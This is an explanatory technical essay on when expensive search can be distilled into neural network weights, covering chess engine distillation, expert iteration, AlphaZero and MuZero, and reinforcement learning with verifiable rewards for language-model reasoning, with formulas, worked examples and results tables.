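# Which tasks resist amortizing expensive search into model weights

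## What it means to move search into the weights

A chess program can choose a move by looking ahead. It tries a move, then the replies to it, then the replies to those, until time runs out, and plays the move that led to the best result. A neural network can instead take in the position and output a move directly. (A neural network is a large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts them until the outputs are right.) Engineers can combine the two methods by running the slow program on many positions, recording its results, and training the network to produce the same results without looking ahead. This moves some of the search computation into the weights. It is called *amortizing* the search, because the heavy computation is done once, during training, and later positions need less.

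In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the assessments of a slow program, Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds to assess each legal move in each position. A position has about thirty legal moves on average, so each took about a second and a half. This produced 15.3 billion assessments and would have taken a single processor 8,864 days. The largest network they trained had 270 million weights. To play, the network scores every legal move and the program picks the one with the highest score. Memorization alone cannot explain the results, because virtually every new game reaches positions that occur in none of the training games.

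On the Elo scale used to rate chess players, a 400-point lead means the stronger side should score about ten points for every one the weaker side gets. In a tournament among programs, the network rated 2299. Stockfish rated 2711 with 50 milliseconds per move, the time used to produce the training data, and 2935 with the full 1.5 seconds available. Against people playing fast games on Lichess, the same network rated 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids the term "grandmaster". It points out that online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings and that nobody has tested these networks at slow, classical time limits. The gap to Stockfish, more than 400 points even at 50 milliseconds per move, is a safer measure of the network's strength.

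In chess and in other problems, *search* means computation done on one problem instance (one position, one equation, one programming task) to find or improve its answer. Looking ahead in chess is search, and so is sampling fifty attempts at a mathematics problem from a language model and keeping one that passes a check. The *policy* is the trained network's choice of a move, an answer or the next token, without extra search. A token is the word or piece of a word that a language model outputs at each step. *Distillation* means training a network to reproduce the output of a slower or stronger process, as Ruoss and colleagues did with Stockfish. A *verifier* is a program or rule that checks whether a proposed answer is correct, such as a set of tests for a piece of code. A *chain of thought* is the intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before its answer.

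*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled attempts is correct. If each attempt at a given problem succeeds with probability *p*, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that solves a problem one time in twenty has a pass@50 of about 92%. This helps in practice only if a verifier can pick out a correct attempt.

### When amortizing pays

Suppose that training costs *T* in total, that search costs *s* per instance, and that the trained policy costs *f*. Answering *n* instances by search costs *ns*. Answering them with the network costs *T* + *nf*. The two bills come out equal at

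*n* = *T* / (*s* − *f*),

and past that point the network is cheaper. If *f* is as large as *s*, the point never comes.

The chess experiment gives a rough example. Counting only the labelling, *T* is 8,864 days, or 766 million seconds. Search takes 1.5 seconds per position. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) puts the network's work at 427 billion arithmetic operations per move, so *f* is about 0.04 seconds on a chip that sustains ten trillion operations a second. *n* is then 766 million divided by 1.46, or roughly 525 million positions. The true figure is higher, because *T* should also include training the network and because a second on such a chip costs more than a second on an ordinary processor.

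The training set held about 530 million positions, almost exactly the 525 million above. This is expected when the labels come from the search that the network will replace, with the same compute per position. Labelling *m* positions then takes *ms* compute, so *n* cannot be smaller than *m*, and the network has to handle more positions than it learned from before it saves any compute. A lab can avoid this by labelling with a search that uses less compute than the one it wants to replace, or by using existing labels. Monroe and colleagues took theirs from an archive of games that an open-source engine, Leela Chess Zero, had played against itself.

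This arithmetic assumes that the policy's answers are as good as the search's, but in chess they are not. The network of Ruoss and colleagues fell 412 points short of the search it learned from. Some of that gap came from the network's design. Monroe and colleagues built a network around the geometry of the board, and it rated 2374 on a single evaluation per move, against 2299 for the older network, with about one fifty-sixth of the computation. So a measured gap can later shrink without any change in the task.

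Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, measured a single network with and without search, after 2.5 days of training on eight consumer graphics cards. Playing its first choice, the network rated 1,658. With 100 search steps per move it rated 2,456, and with 100,000 steps, an estimated 3.5 seconds per move on one such card, 3,251. Anyone who put 3.5 seconds into the formula as *s* would be comparing unlike goods. The bare policy can stand in only for a search of fewer than 100 steps, which costs a thousandth as much or less, and a smaller *s* pushes *n* up in proportion. (Braun's search also needs the trained network to guide it, so keeping the search would not save *T* either.)

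Part of the shortfall may come from what the network copies. Leela's networks learn to reproduce visit counts, which record how often the search tried each move. Miłosz and colleagues see two mismatches. Visit counts are only a noisy guide to which move wins when the network must play on without search. The training games also came from a player that searched, whereas the bare network steers its games into different positions. They removed both mismatches by training Monroe's network further on games it played against itself without search. In about two thousand training steps, its accuracy on tactical puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, while its playing strength stayed level or rose slightly. A longer run might do better, but the small gain is weak evidence that these mismatches don't explain most of what search adds.

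### Three things that "amortized" can mean

In the strictest sense, a model has amortized a search when it produces the answer in one pass through the network, as with Monroe's single evaluation per move. People also use the word when the model still writes a chain of thought but a shorter one, reaching in 300 tokens an answer that used to take 3,000. They also use it when one sample now does what many samples did, so that pass@1 after training comes close to pass@50 before it, though each attempt may be as long as ever.

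A task may resist being solved in one forward pass even if training can reduce the number of samples it needs. One example is squaring a number a thousand times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by some fixed large number. Nobody knows a way to skip ahead without the factors of the large number. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, typically far fewer than a thousand, and uses each one once per pass. *Going in circles is the way forward* (Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, 2020) describes the general problem. A network with loops can reuse the same parts for any number of steps. In principle, engineers can unroll any finite loop into a network without cycles, but each turn of the loop adds depth, and some of the resulting networks are too big to build or train.

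A model that writes down every remainder doesn't have this trouble with depth, since each step gets its own forward pass, but it can still make errors. If it gets each of the thousand steps right 99.7% of the time, it completes the whole chain about one time in twenty. If training on its successful attempts raises its per-step accuracy to 99.99%, it completes the chain nine times in ten. One sample then replaces dozens, but the model still writes out all thousand steps.

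### Where the word comes from

A firm amortizes a large cost by spreading it over the years in which it uses what it bought. Researchers in statistical inference, which means working back from observations to their likely causes, borrowed the term. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) used "amortized inference" for algorithms that do computation up front so they can answer a wide range of later queries quickly.

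Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, applied the idea to human psychology. They observed that most inference algorithms are memoryless, so answering the same question twice takes twice as much computation. People do not start over each time. For example, most viewers cannot at first make out the dalmatian in a certain blotchy picture, but once they have found it, they recognize it instantly from then on. To test for reuse in reasoning, Gershman and Goodman asked 146 people to judge which officers in a military hierarchy would defect. One of the harder questions contained a simpler one as a part. A person's answer to the simpler question helped to predict their answer to the harder one when the simpler question came first (a correlation of 0.28), but not when it came second. A second experiment found that people also answered faster when they could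 reuse a part. The correlation is weak, but it is in the direction that reuse would produce.

For Gershman and Goodman, amortization meant that a mind stores partial answers and recombines them. In machine learning, the term has a narrower meaning. *Meta-Amortized Variational Inference and Learning* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2019) describes it as replacing a separate optimization for every observation with one learned function that predicts the result. The quality lost by this replacement is called the *amortization gap*.

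Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a blog post from the AI safety company Conjecture, applies the distinction to AI systems in general. Direct optimization computes the best response to each new situation as it arises. The standard example is Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible moves and concentrates on the promising branches. Amortized optimization learns a function from problems to solutions using a set of solved examples, then applies that function to new problems. Millidge's main point is that a direct optimizer can use more computing power to search deeper, limited only by the exponential growth of the tree, while an amortized optimizer can use it only to fit its data better. A better fit won't produce a solution of the required quality if the data contain none.

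Readers disputed how sharp this line is. One commenter on Millidge's post argued that a network might well do something like a search within a single pass, and Miłosz and colleagues do cite evidence of learned look-ahead inside one of Leela's networks. Another reader compared two methods used with language models. In rejection sampling, the model generates many answers to each question and a scoring network picks the best, so the extra computation is repeated at every use. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains the model against the same scoring network until a single answer is good enough, which is amortization in the sense that fewer samples are needed. A third objection was that in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, extra computing power mostly goes into generating more experience, so the data do not stay fixed.

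This last objection describes what the strongest systems do. Millidge notes that most of them are hybrids, in which a policy suggests moves and the search examines them. If the policy is then trained on the search results, each round of search starts from a better policy and finds better answers to train on. This loop is called *expert iteration*, and its best-known example is AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. The loop *stalls* when further rounds bring little or no improvement with a practical amount of compute.

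Moving search into the weights can fail in four ways. First, search may find too few successes to learn from; Millidge calls obtaining a dataset of solutions the key challenge of the amortized approach. Second, there may be no fast network that can hold the result, as with a sequential computation that needs more layers than anyone can build. Third, a suitable network may exist, but training may fail to find it. For instance, once a move's probability reaches zero, learning from sampled play cannot restore it, as Miłosz and colleagues point out, because the move is never tried again. Fourth, imitation may copy the form of the search but not its logic, so that a model writes guesses, doubts and corrections that look like a search but do not rule out wrong answers.

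## How expert iteration and AlphaZero work

A fixed teacher, like the Stockfish engine that Ruoss and colleagues trained their model to imitate, limits how good the student can get. Once the student has copied all it can, more training on the same teacher's moves brings little improvement. Expert iteration raises this limit after every round because the teacher improves too.

### The apprentice and the expert

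Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced the method under that name. They call the fast network the apprentice and the slow tree search the expert. One round has four steps:

1. The apprentice plays against itself, without search, to produce a set of positions.
2. The expert searches each position, and the program records which moves the search favored.
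3. A new apprentice learns to predict those records.
4. The new apprentice, which is fast enough for the search to consult at every branch, goes into the expert's search as a guide, steering it toward promising moves.

Anthony and colleagues tested the method on 9×9 Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagonal cells. One player tries to connect the top edge to the bottom, and the other tries to connect the left edge to the right. The first expert was a Monte Carlo tree search that used no neural network and ran 10,000 simulations per move. In each simulation, the program moved down the tree to a position it had not yet stored, then played random moves to the end of the game to estimate who was winning there.

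They first trained an apprentice on 100,000 of this expert's decisions, then added three more batches of the same size. Playing without search, the apprentice won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied, so the two were about level. They then used the apprentice to guide the search, and the guided search won 97% of its games against the unguided one. The network halved the search's speed, so the fair comparison is an unguided search with twice the simulations, which won only 56% against the same opponent.

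The apprentice's strength also depends on what the program records about the expert. One apprentice learned only the move that the expert chose, while another learned the share of simulations that the expert spent on each move. They predicted the expert's choice about equally well (wrong 47.0% and 47.7% of the time), but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger. The shares show when two moves are nearly equal, so training can favor accuracy on the decisions where a mistake does more harm.

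Starting from the best apprentice, Anthony and colleagues ran three more rounds of 243,000 expert moves each. They compared this with training the same network by REINFORCE, a method without search that makes moves more likely if they came from games the network won. For the same number of network evaluations, expert iteration produced stronger networks, which improved in every round. A longer run added a second output to the network, an estimate of who would win. Using 10,000 simulations per move, the final search won 75.3% of games against MoHex 1.0, a version of the program that had dominated computer Hex tournaments, when MoHex had the same number of simulations, and 59.3% when MoHex had ten times as many. A stronger MoHex 2.0 already existed, but they couldn't obtain it. The apprentice was still improving when the run ended, so the experiment does not show where the improvement would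 have stopped.

### AlphaZero's search, targets and loss

DeepMind's AlphaZero applies the same idea at a much larger scale. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the program started from random weights and had only the rules of the game. A single network takes in a position *s* and outputs a probability *P*(*s*, *a*) for each legal move *a*, called the prior, and a value *v* between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win).

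Each simulation starts from the current position and walks down the tree. At every position on the way, it takes the move with the highest *Q* + *U*. According to Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, the chosen move maximizes

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* · *P*(*s*, *a*) · √(Σ *N*(*s*, *b*)) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*)).

*N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the search has already taken move *a* from this position, and the sum runs over all legal moves *b*. *Q* is the average value that the search has found after move *a*. The rest of the expression is *U*, a bonus for exploring. It is large for moves to which the network gives a high probability, and it shrinks as a move collects visits. It grows slowly while the search visits other moves, so the search eventually tries neglected moves. The constant *c* sets the weight of the bonus.

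When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once. The search then includes the result in the average for each move on the path, flipping the sign at each level because what is good for one player is bad for the other. AlphaZero makes no random playouts.

In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move. It then divided each move's visits by the total to get a probability distribution π, and picked the move to play at random from π. The distribution also became the training target for the prior. At the end of the game, the result *z* (−1, 0 or +1, from the point of view of the player to move) became the value target for every position in the game. The network's weights θ then shifted to reduce the loss

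*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*) + *k*‖θ‖²,

where *p*(*a*) is the network's current probability for move *a*. The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the result. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the search's visit shares. The third, with a small constant *k*, keeps the weights from growing large.

The chess version of AlphaZero trained for nine hours on 44 million games, with 5,000 specialized chips generating the games and 64 more training the network. In a 100-game match at one minute per move, it beat the 2016 champion version of Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish.

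### An example with three moves

Suppose a position has three legal moves. Move A is worth 0.1, B is worth 0.5, and C, a sacrifice that looks bad at first, is worth 0.9. The network's prior is 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. For simplicity, let *c* = 1, let the search run ten simulations, and let each visit to a move return its true value. An unvisited move has *Q* = 0, and ties go to the move with the higher prior.

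In the first simulation all three scores are zero, so the search takes A. In the second, A scores 0.1 + 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.40, B scores 0.30 and C scores 0.10, so it takes A again. In the third, A has dropped to 0.38 and B has risen to 0.42, so the search tries B, finds a value of 0.5, and takes B for the next five simulations. It takes A in the ninth and B in the tenth. The visit counts for A, B and C are 3, 7 and 0, so the new target is 0.3, 0.7 and 0.

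The policy term of the loss is 1.00 with the old prior and falls to its minimum of 0.61 when the network's probabilities match the target exactly. Suppose training reaches this minimum and the loop runs again.

| | A | B | C | Average value of a move drawn from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | |
| Starting prior | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| After round 1 (3, 7 and 0 visits) | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.38 |
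| After round 2 (1, 9 and 0 visits) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.46 |
| After round 3 (0, 10 and 0 visits) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

Every round after round 3 gives the same result. The policy has settled on a move worth 0.5 when a move worth 0.9 was available. More simulations at the start would have prevented this. From the starting prior, the search first tries C in simulation 33, and a search of 100 simulations visits the three moves 7, 25 and 68 times. But after round 1, C has a prior of zero, so its *U* is always zero and the search will never try it, however many simulations it runs.

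Real networks do not output exact zeros, and AlphaZero adds random noise to the prior at the current position so that the search occasionally tries unlikely moves. The noise makes this trap less likely but doesn't remove it.

### Why the loop climbs, and where it stops

The policy in the example improved from 0.30 to 0.50 because search is usually a *policy-improvement* step. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives the condition that the move chosen after the search must be worth at least as much, on average, as a move drawn from the prior. In symbols, E[*q*(chosen move)] ≥ Σ π(*a*)*q*(*a*), where π here is the prior and *q*(*a*) is the true value of move *a*. If this holds, copying the search gives a policy at least as good as the prior, and the next search starts from that policy.

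Grill and colleagues proved that AlphaZero's visit counts come close to solving a tidy optimization problem. The solution is the distribution *y* over moves that maximizes

Σ *q*(*a*)*y*(*a*) − λ · KL(prior, *y*),

where *q*(*a*) is now the search's own estimate, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *y* has moved from the prior. The weight λ equals *c*√*N* / (number of moves + *N*), with *N* the total number of simulations, so it shrinks as the search gets longer. A short search stays close to the network's opinion and a long one can overrule it. In the example, λ is 0.24 at ten simulations and 0.10 at a hundred. The exact solution after the first ten is 0.29, 0.67 and 0.04, against visit shares of 0.3, 0.7 and 0. Grill and colleagues therefore proposed using the exact solution in place of the visit counts, which would have kept move C alive. Their modified AlphaZero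 did better than the original, especially with few simulations.

With few simulations, search can make play worse than sampling from the prior. Danihelka and colleagues give an example with three moves worth 0, 0 and 1 and priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A move drawn from the prior is worth 0.2 on average, but a search that uses two simulations to try the two most likely moves and plays the better one gets 0. In practice, MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero, failed to learn 9×9 Go, which has up to 82 legal moves, with 16 or fewer simulations per move. Danihelka and colleagues changed how the search samples moves and how it treats untried moves, and their version learned with only two simulations. So a training loop that stalls because its search is too short may need a better search rather than more simulations.

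Anthony and colleagues named two factors that control how fast expert iteration learns. One is how far the expert exceeds the apprentice that guides it. The other is how close the next apprentice comes to the expert. Call the expert's lead *g*, and let φ be the share of that lead that the next apprentice captures. Then

strength of next apprentice = strength of current apprentice + φ · *g*.

The network stops improving when either φ or *g* is zero. This can happen at any level of play, because the equation has no term for perfect play. In the example, φ was 1 throughout, but *g* went from 0.08 to 0.08 to 0.04 to 0 before the search had found the best move. If the network cannot represent what the search finds, or training fails to teach it, φ is zero and the expert stays ahead by the same margin in every round.

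*Policy Gradient Search* provides evidence that *g*, the gain from search, shrinks during training. Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019) took networks from three points in a training run on 9×9 Hex and measured how much strength an 800-simulation tree search added to each. It added 481 Elo points early in training, 244 about halfway and 171 at the end. A fully trained AlphaZero-style network gained 123, though on a 13×13 board the gain was still 269. Some of the decline may come from playing matches from every legal opening move, because many openings decide the game between strong players and leave less for search to add. They also compared training loops with stronger and weaker experts, and the differences between the resulting networks compounded over training.

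The first Hex experiment is a good case for φ because the apprentice matched the expert it had copied. But Anthony, Tian and Barber also cite earlier work on Atari video games in which a network played much worse than the tree search it imitated, even after training on 800,000 of the search's moves.

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) describes a training loop that stopped short of perfect play in games where a solver can check every move. In Connect Four, AlphaZero matched the solver on 78.5% of moves, and all 60 test games contained at least one mismatch. Some mismatches were only slower wins, since the solver prefers the fastest win, but in at least one game AlphaZero gave up a winning position. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square together with everything below and to the right of it, and whoever takes the top-left corner loses. On a 10×11 Chomp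 board, AlphaZero chose a best move 47.4% of the time.

They then trained a second version with an extra loss term that rewarded the solver's moves. On the 10×11 Chomp board, it played all 60 games without a mistake, though it still erred about one time in six on positions reached by random moves. The same kind of network could therefore represent a much better policy than the ordinary loop had found, which suggests that the search was supplying poor targets. In Connect Four, the extra term raised the match rate only to 84.9%, and the network played no perfect game. Part of the problem may be φ, since the network fell short even with the solver's perfect moves as targets. But the ordinary search targets were still in the loss and may have conflicted with the solver's.

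### What search adds in training and in play

AlphaZero's search needs the rules of the game to know what position follows each move. MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), removes this requirement. Its network has three parts. The first turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, called the hidden state. The second predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward from a hidden state and a move. The third takes a hidden state and outputs a prior and a value, as in AlphaZero. The search runs entirely on hidden states.

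In training, MuZero follows a recorded game for five steps. At each step, it compares its predicted reward with the actual reward, its predicted value with the observed value, and its prior over moves with the share of search visits each move received, then adds up the three errors. Its hidden state does not have to resemble the real board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and set a new record on a benchmark of 57 Atari games.

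MuZero uses search to compute training targets, to choose moves during training (which determines the positions the network sees), and to choose moves after training. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) switched these uses on and off across eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and 9×9 Go. On their scale, an untrained policy scores 0% and the full MuZero scores 100%.

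| Where the agent used deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (targets looked one step ahead) | 46.7% |
| Training targets only | 68.5% |
| Choosing moves in training only | 66.7% |
| Both uses in training | 90.3% |
| Both uses in training, and in play | 100% |

On most of the tasks, search helped mainly during training, by supplying better targets and more useful experience. It added little during play, except in 9×9 Go and Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a jointed pendulum. Shallow search was often enough. Even in Sokoban and Go, trees only two steps deep gave reasonable results in training. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that many popular test environments may not require much sophisticated reasoning.

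Longer searches during play could also hurt performance. With 625 simulations per move, the median score was 4.7 points below the baseline, perhaps because errors in the learned model build up. Performance collapsed when the guided search was replaced with one that tried all moves evenly, even with a perfect simulator. The network's values were unreliable for moves that its own policy rarely made, and the new search visited those moves as often as any others.

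Schrittwieser and colleagues had found a similar split. In Atari, MuZero played well even when it chose actions from the policy alone, and searching beyond about 100 simulations brought little further gain. In Go, MuZero kept getting stronger with searches up to a hundred times longer than those it had trained with. Training had moved most of the benefit of search into the weights in Atari, but not in Go.

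Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026) question whether training needs a tree search at all. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, they trained a network to predict only the value of a position. Their program sets the training target by trying every legal move, evaluating each resulting position with the network, and taking the best value. It searches no deeper and usually doesn't wait for the end of the game. They compared it with their own implementation of AlphaZero on Connect Four and 7×7 Hex, where a solver gives the true values.

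The simple method learned more accurate values in both games. In play it needed at most 7 network evaluations per move in Connect Four and 49 in Hex, compared with 512 for AlphaZero. Head to head, with a win scored as +1 and a loss as −1, it did slightly worse than AlphaZero in Connect Four (an average of −0.09 per game) and clearly better in Hex (+0.38).

This seems to conflict with the 46.7% that Hamrick and colleagues measured for one-step look-ahead. The results probably differ because Boige and colleagues' program had the exact rules and checked every legal move, while MuZero had to rely on a learned model. Boige and colleagues' games are also small, and the one-step player did not keep its advantage in larger ones. On Othello and 9×9 Go, it lost to MiniZero, an open AlphaZero implementation that used 200 simulations per move. But when Boige and colleagues used their network's values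 in MiniZero's search, MiniZero got stronger in both games. They conclude that search may matter more for allocating computation during play than for learning good values. They have not tested this on chess or full-size Go.

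## How the same loop trains language models to reason

A mathematics problem in plain English has no list of legal moves for a tree search to try. A language model can still search more crudely by writing several solutions. A verifier picks out the correct ones, and the model trains on them before the next round.

### STaR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR* (short for Self-Taught Reasoner), built an early version of this loop and named expert iteration as its inspiration. They started with GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, and a large set of questions for which they had the final answers but no worked solutions. One round has four steps:

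1. The model sees about ten worked examples, then writes out its reasoning and an answer for every question.
2. The program keeps the reasoning that ended in the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the program adds the right answer to the prompt as a hint, and the model writes reasoning that leads to it. The program keeps these attempts too if they succeed, but deletes the hint.
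4. The original model trains on everything kept, and the resulting model starts the next round.

Zelikman and colleagues call the third step rationalization. They added it because the loop otherwise trains only on questions that the model already answers correctly, so progress ends when the model solves no new ones in a round. At that point *g*, the gain from search defined in the previous section, has fallen to zero.

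The method worked well on simple tasks. Before training, GPT-J added two-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. After 16 rounds, it scored 89.5% on sums of up to five digits, compared with 76.3% for a model trained to give answers without reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, it scored 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a model thirty times larger trained directly on the answers.

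The filter checks only the final answer. CommonsenseQA offers five choices, so a random guess with nonsense reasoning passes one time in five. The search also made only one attempt per question in each round, plus one more with the hint.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Later systems sample several answers to each problem and learn from the failures as well as the successes. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. A common version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question, the model writes a group of *G* answers, and the verifier gives each one a reward *r*, usually 1 if correct and 0 if not. Training then adjusts the weights θ to raise the following quantity, averaged over questions, as set out in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024):

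(1/*G*) Σᵢ [ min(ρᵢ*A*ᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) *A*ᵢ) − β · KL ], where *A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of *r*) / (standard deviation of *r*).

The advantage *A*ᵢ measures how much better answer *i* did than the rest of its group. The ratio ρᵢ is the answer's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. The clip limits ρᵢ to a narrow band around 1 so that one batch cannot move the model too far. The last term, weighted by β, penalizes drifting from a reference model.

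Suppose a group has eight answers and one is correct. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the correct answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. If seven are correct, each of them gets +0.38 and the wrong answer gets −2.65. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

An older method, PPO, estimates the advantage with a second network about as large as the model itself. GRPO saves memory by comparing answers to the same question with each other instead, so it often uses many more samples per question, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

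Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, point out that the formula reduces to ordinary fine-tuning if every answer is correct and has an advantage of 1. STaR therefore amounts to weighting correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0. GRPO gives larger weights to rare successes and negative weights to failures. Both methods search by sampling and distill the successes into the model.

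### How this differs from AlphaZero

AlphaZero searches a tree, whereas GRPO samples complete answers independently, so its slow expert is just the model plus a filter. If an answer goes wrong at line 40, no program returns to line 39 to try something else.

AlphaZero also gets a separate training target for every move, whereas in RLVR the verifier judges the whole answer and every token in it gets the same advantage. If an answer has nine sound steps and a slip at the end, every step is treated as a failure. Yao and colleagues describe the reverse, in which the model writes faulty code, then notices and corrects it, and GRPO reinforces the faulty code along with the correction.

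Games in self-play stay hard because the opponent improves along with the player, whereas training with a verifier uses a fixed set of problems, which become easy. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion weights, on about 7,500 problems for 20 passes, with eight answers per problem in each pass. The share of problems on which at least seven of the eight answers were correct rose from 16.0% to 64.3%, leaving the model little to learn from most of the set.

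AlphaZero started from random weights, whereas RLVR starts from a model pretrained on a great deal of text. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, see this pretraining as both a help and a limit. There are too many possible texts to find a correct solution by trying random ones, so RLVR could not succeed without pretraining. But nearly everything the model samples resembles what it could already write.

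### How many samples one sample replaces

RLVR reduces the number of attempts a model needs, but each attempt may stay as long as before or grow longer. Chen and colleagues report pass@k for their model before and after GRPO, which can be compared to measure how many tries the training replaced. AIME, the hardest of these benchmarks, is an American competition with 30 problems a year.

| Benchmark | Before training, 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 4 attempts | 256 attempts | After GRPO, 1 attempt |
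|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% | 76.2% | 83.8% | 96.2% | 77.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5% | 38.5% | 47.5% | 78.5% | 39.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% | 11.4% | 16.0% | 53.3% | 10.8% |

On all three, one attempt after training matched about two attempts before it, a small part of what 256 attempts could find. The comparison slightly understates the benefit of training, because choosing between the untrained model's two attempts requires a verifier. Training larger models for longer may replace more attempts.

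Needing fewer attempts does not always save tokens, because each attempt may be longer. If the model makes one attempt at each problem, the number of tokens per correct answer is the average length of an attempt divided by pass@1. On MATH-500, pass@1 rose by a factor of 1.2, so attempts 20% longer would cancel the saving. On OlympiadBench, they would have to be 39% longer. Some training runs allow attempts to grow much more than this. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) doubled the model's context window from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens to help with tasks that need long reasoning.

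Training also uses many samples. In one of Yue and colleagues' experiments, the model answered 128 problems eight times each in every one of 450 training steps, for a total of 460,800 answers. The training set had 2,000 problems, so the model made about 230 attempts at each. The table follows Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, through this run.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
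|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Before training, the model solved 67.2% of the training problems when given 256 attempts at each, and 9.9% with a single attempt. Training closed 57% of this gap, but only 31% of the corresponding gap on new problems. After step 150, most of the improvement was limited to the training problems.

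### Does training add abilities?

The last column of the table started a dispute because pass@256 fell while pass@1 rose. The trained model was more reliable but solved fewer problems when given 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion weights, on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. Given 128 attempts, a 32-billion-weight model solved about 9% more problems before training than after it on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions. They concluded that this kind of training makes a model better at finding answers it could already produce and does not teach it new ways to reason.

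Lists of solved problems support them. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems before training and 19 after, and all 19 were among the original 23. In a sample of programming problems, an untrained model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including 19 that the untrained model had also solved.

When *k* is high, a model can reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting a given answer within 1,024 tries, the number Yue and colleagues used for AIME 2024. To check for this, they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The untrained model had at least one sound solution for five of six such problems, and the trained model did for four of six. Programming is a stronger check because a guess is very unlikely to pass a set of tests, and the pattern was the same there.

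There is less evidence for the paper's claim that every reasoning path of the trained model was already present in the untrained one. The claim rests partly on a test of whether the untrained model assigns high probability to the trained model's answers. That test covered two problems, with 16 answers from each model to each problem.

#### Training for longer

Results from ProRL, a 2025 method developed largely at Nvidia that trains models for much longer, cast doubt on this conclusion. According to Yao and colleagues, the argument was that earlier studies stopped too soon for new abilities to develop, and that longer training lets a model reach solutions it could not find before. But ProRL eventually stalled too. Liu and colleagues, many of whom had worked on it, report that their 1.5-billion-weight model stopped improving at mathematics after 3,000 steps and then got worse.

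They restarted progress by sampling 512 answers per problem instead of 16. By their explanation, when a group of answers scores well overall, the update lowers the probability of everything outside the group, including correct answers the model didn't sample. A correct answer with a probability of 1% is missing from 85% of groups of 16 but from only 0.6% of groups of 512. In a simulation with 10,000 correct answers among 128,000, training with small groups lowered the probability of some correct answers, while training with very large groups did not. Both the simulation and the proof treat an answer as a single token, whereas real reasoning spans many tokens.

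The new gains show that the training method, not a fixed limit of the model, caused the plateau at 3,000 steps. The gains do not settle the dispute, because the starting model might still have found the same answers with enough attempts, as Yue and colleagues argue. Yue and colleagues had already tried raising the number of answers from 8 to 32, which improved pass@128 slightly but left the trained model behind the untrained one.

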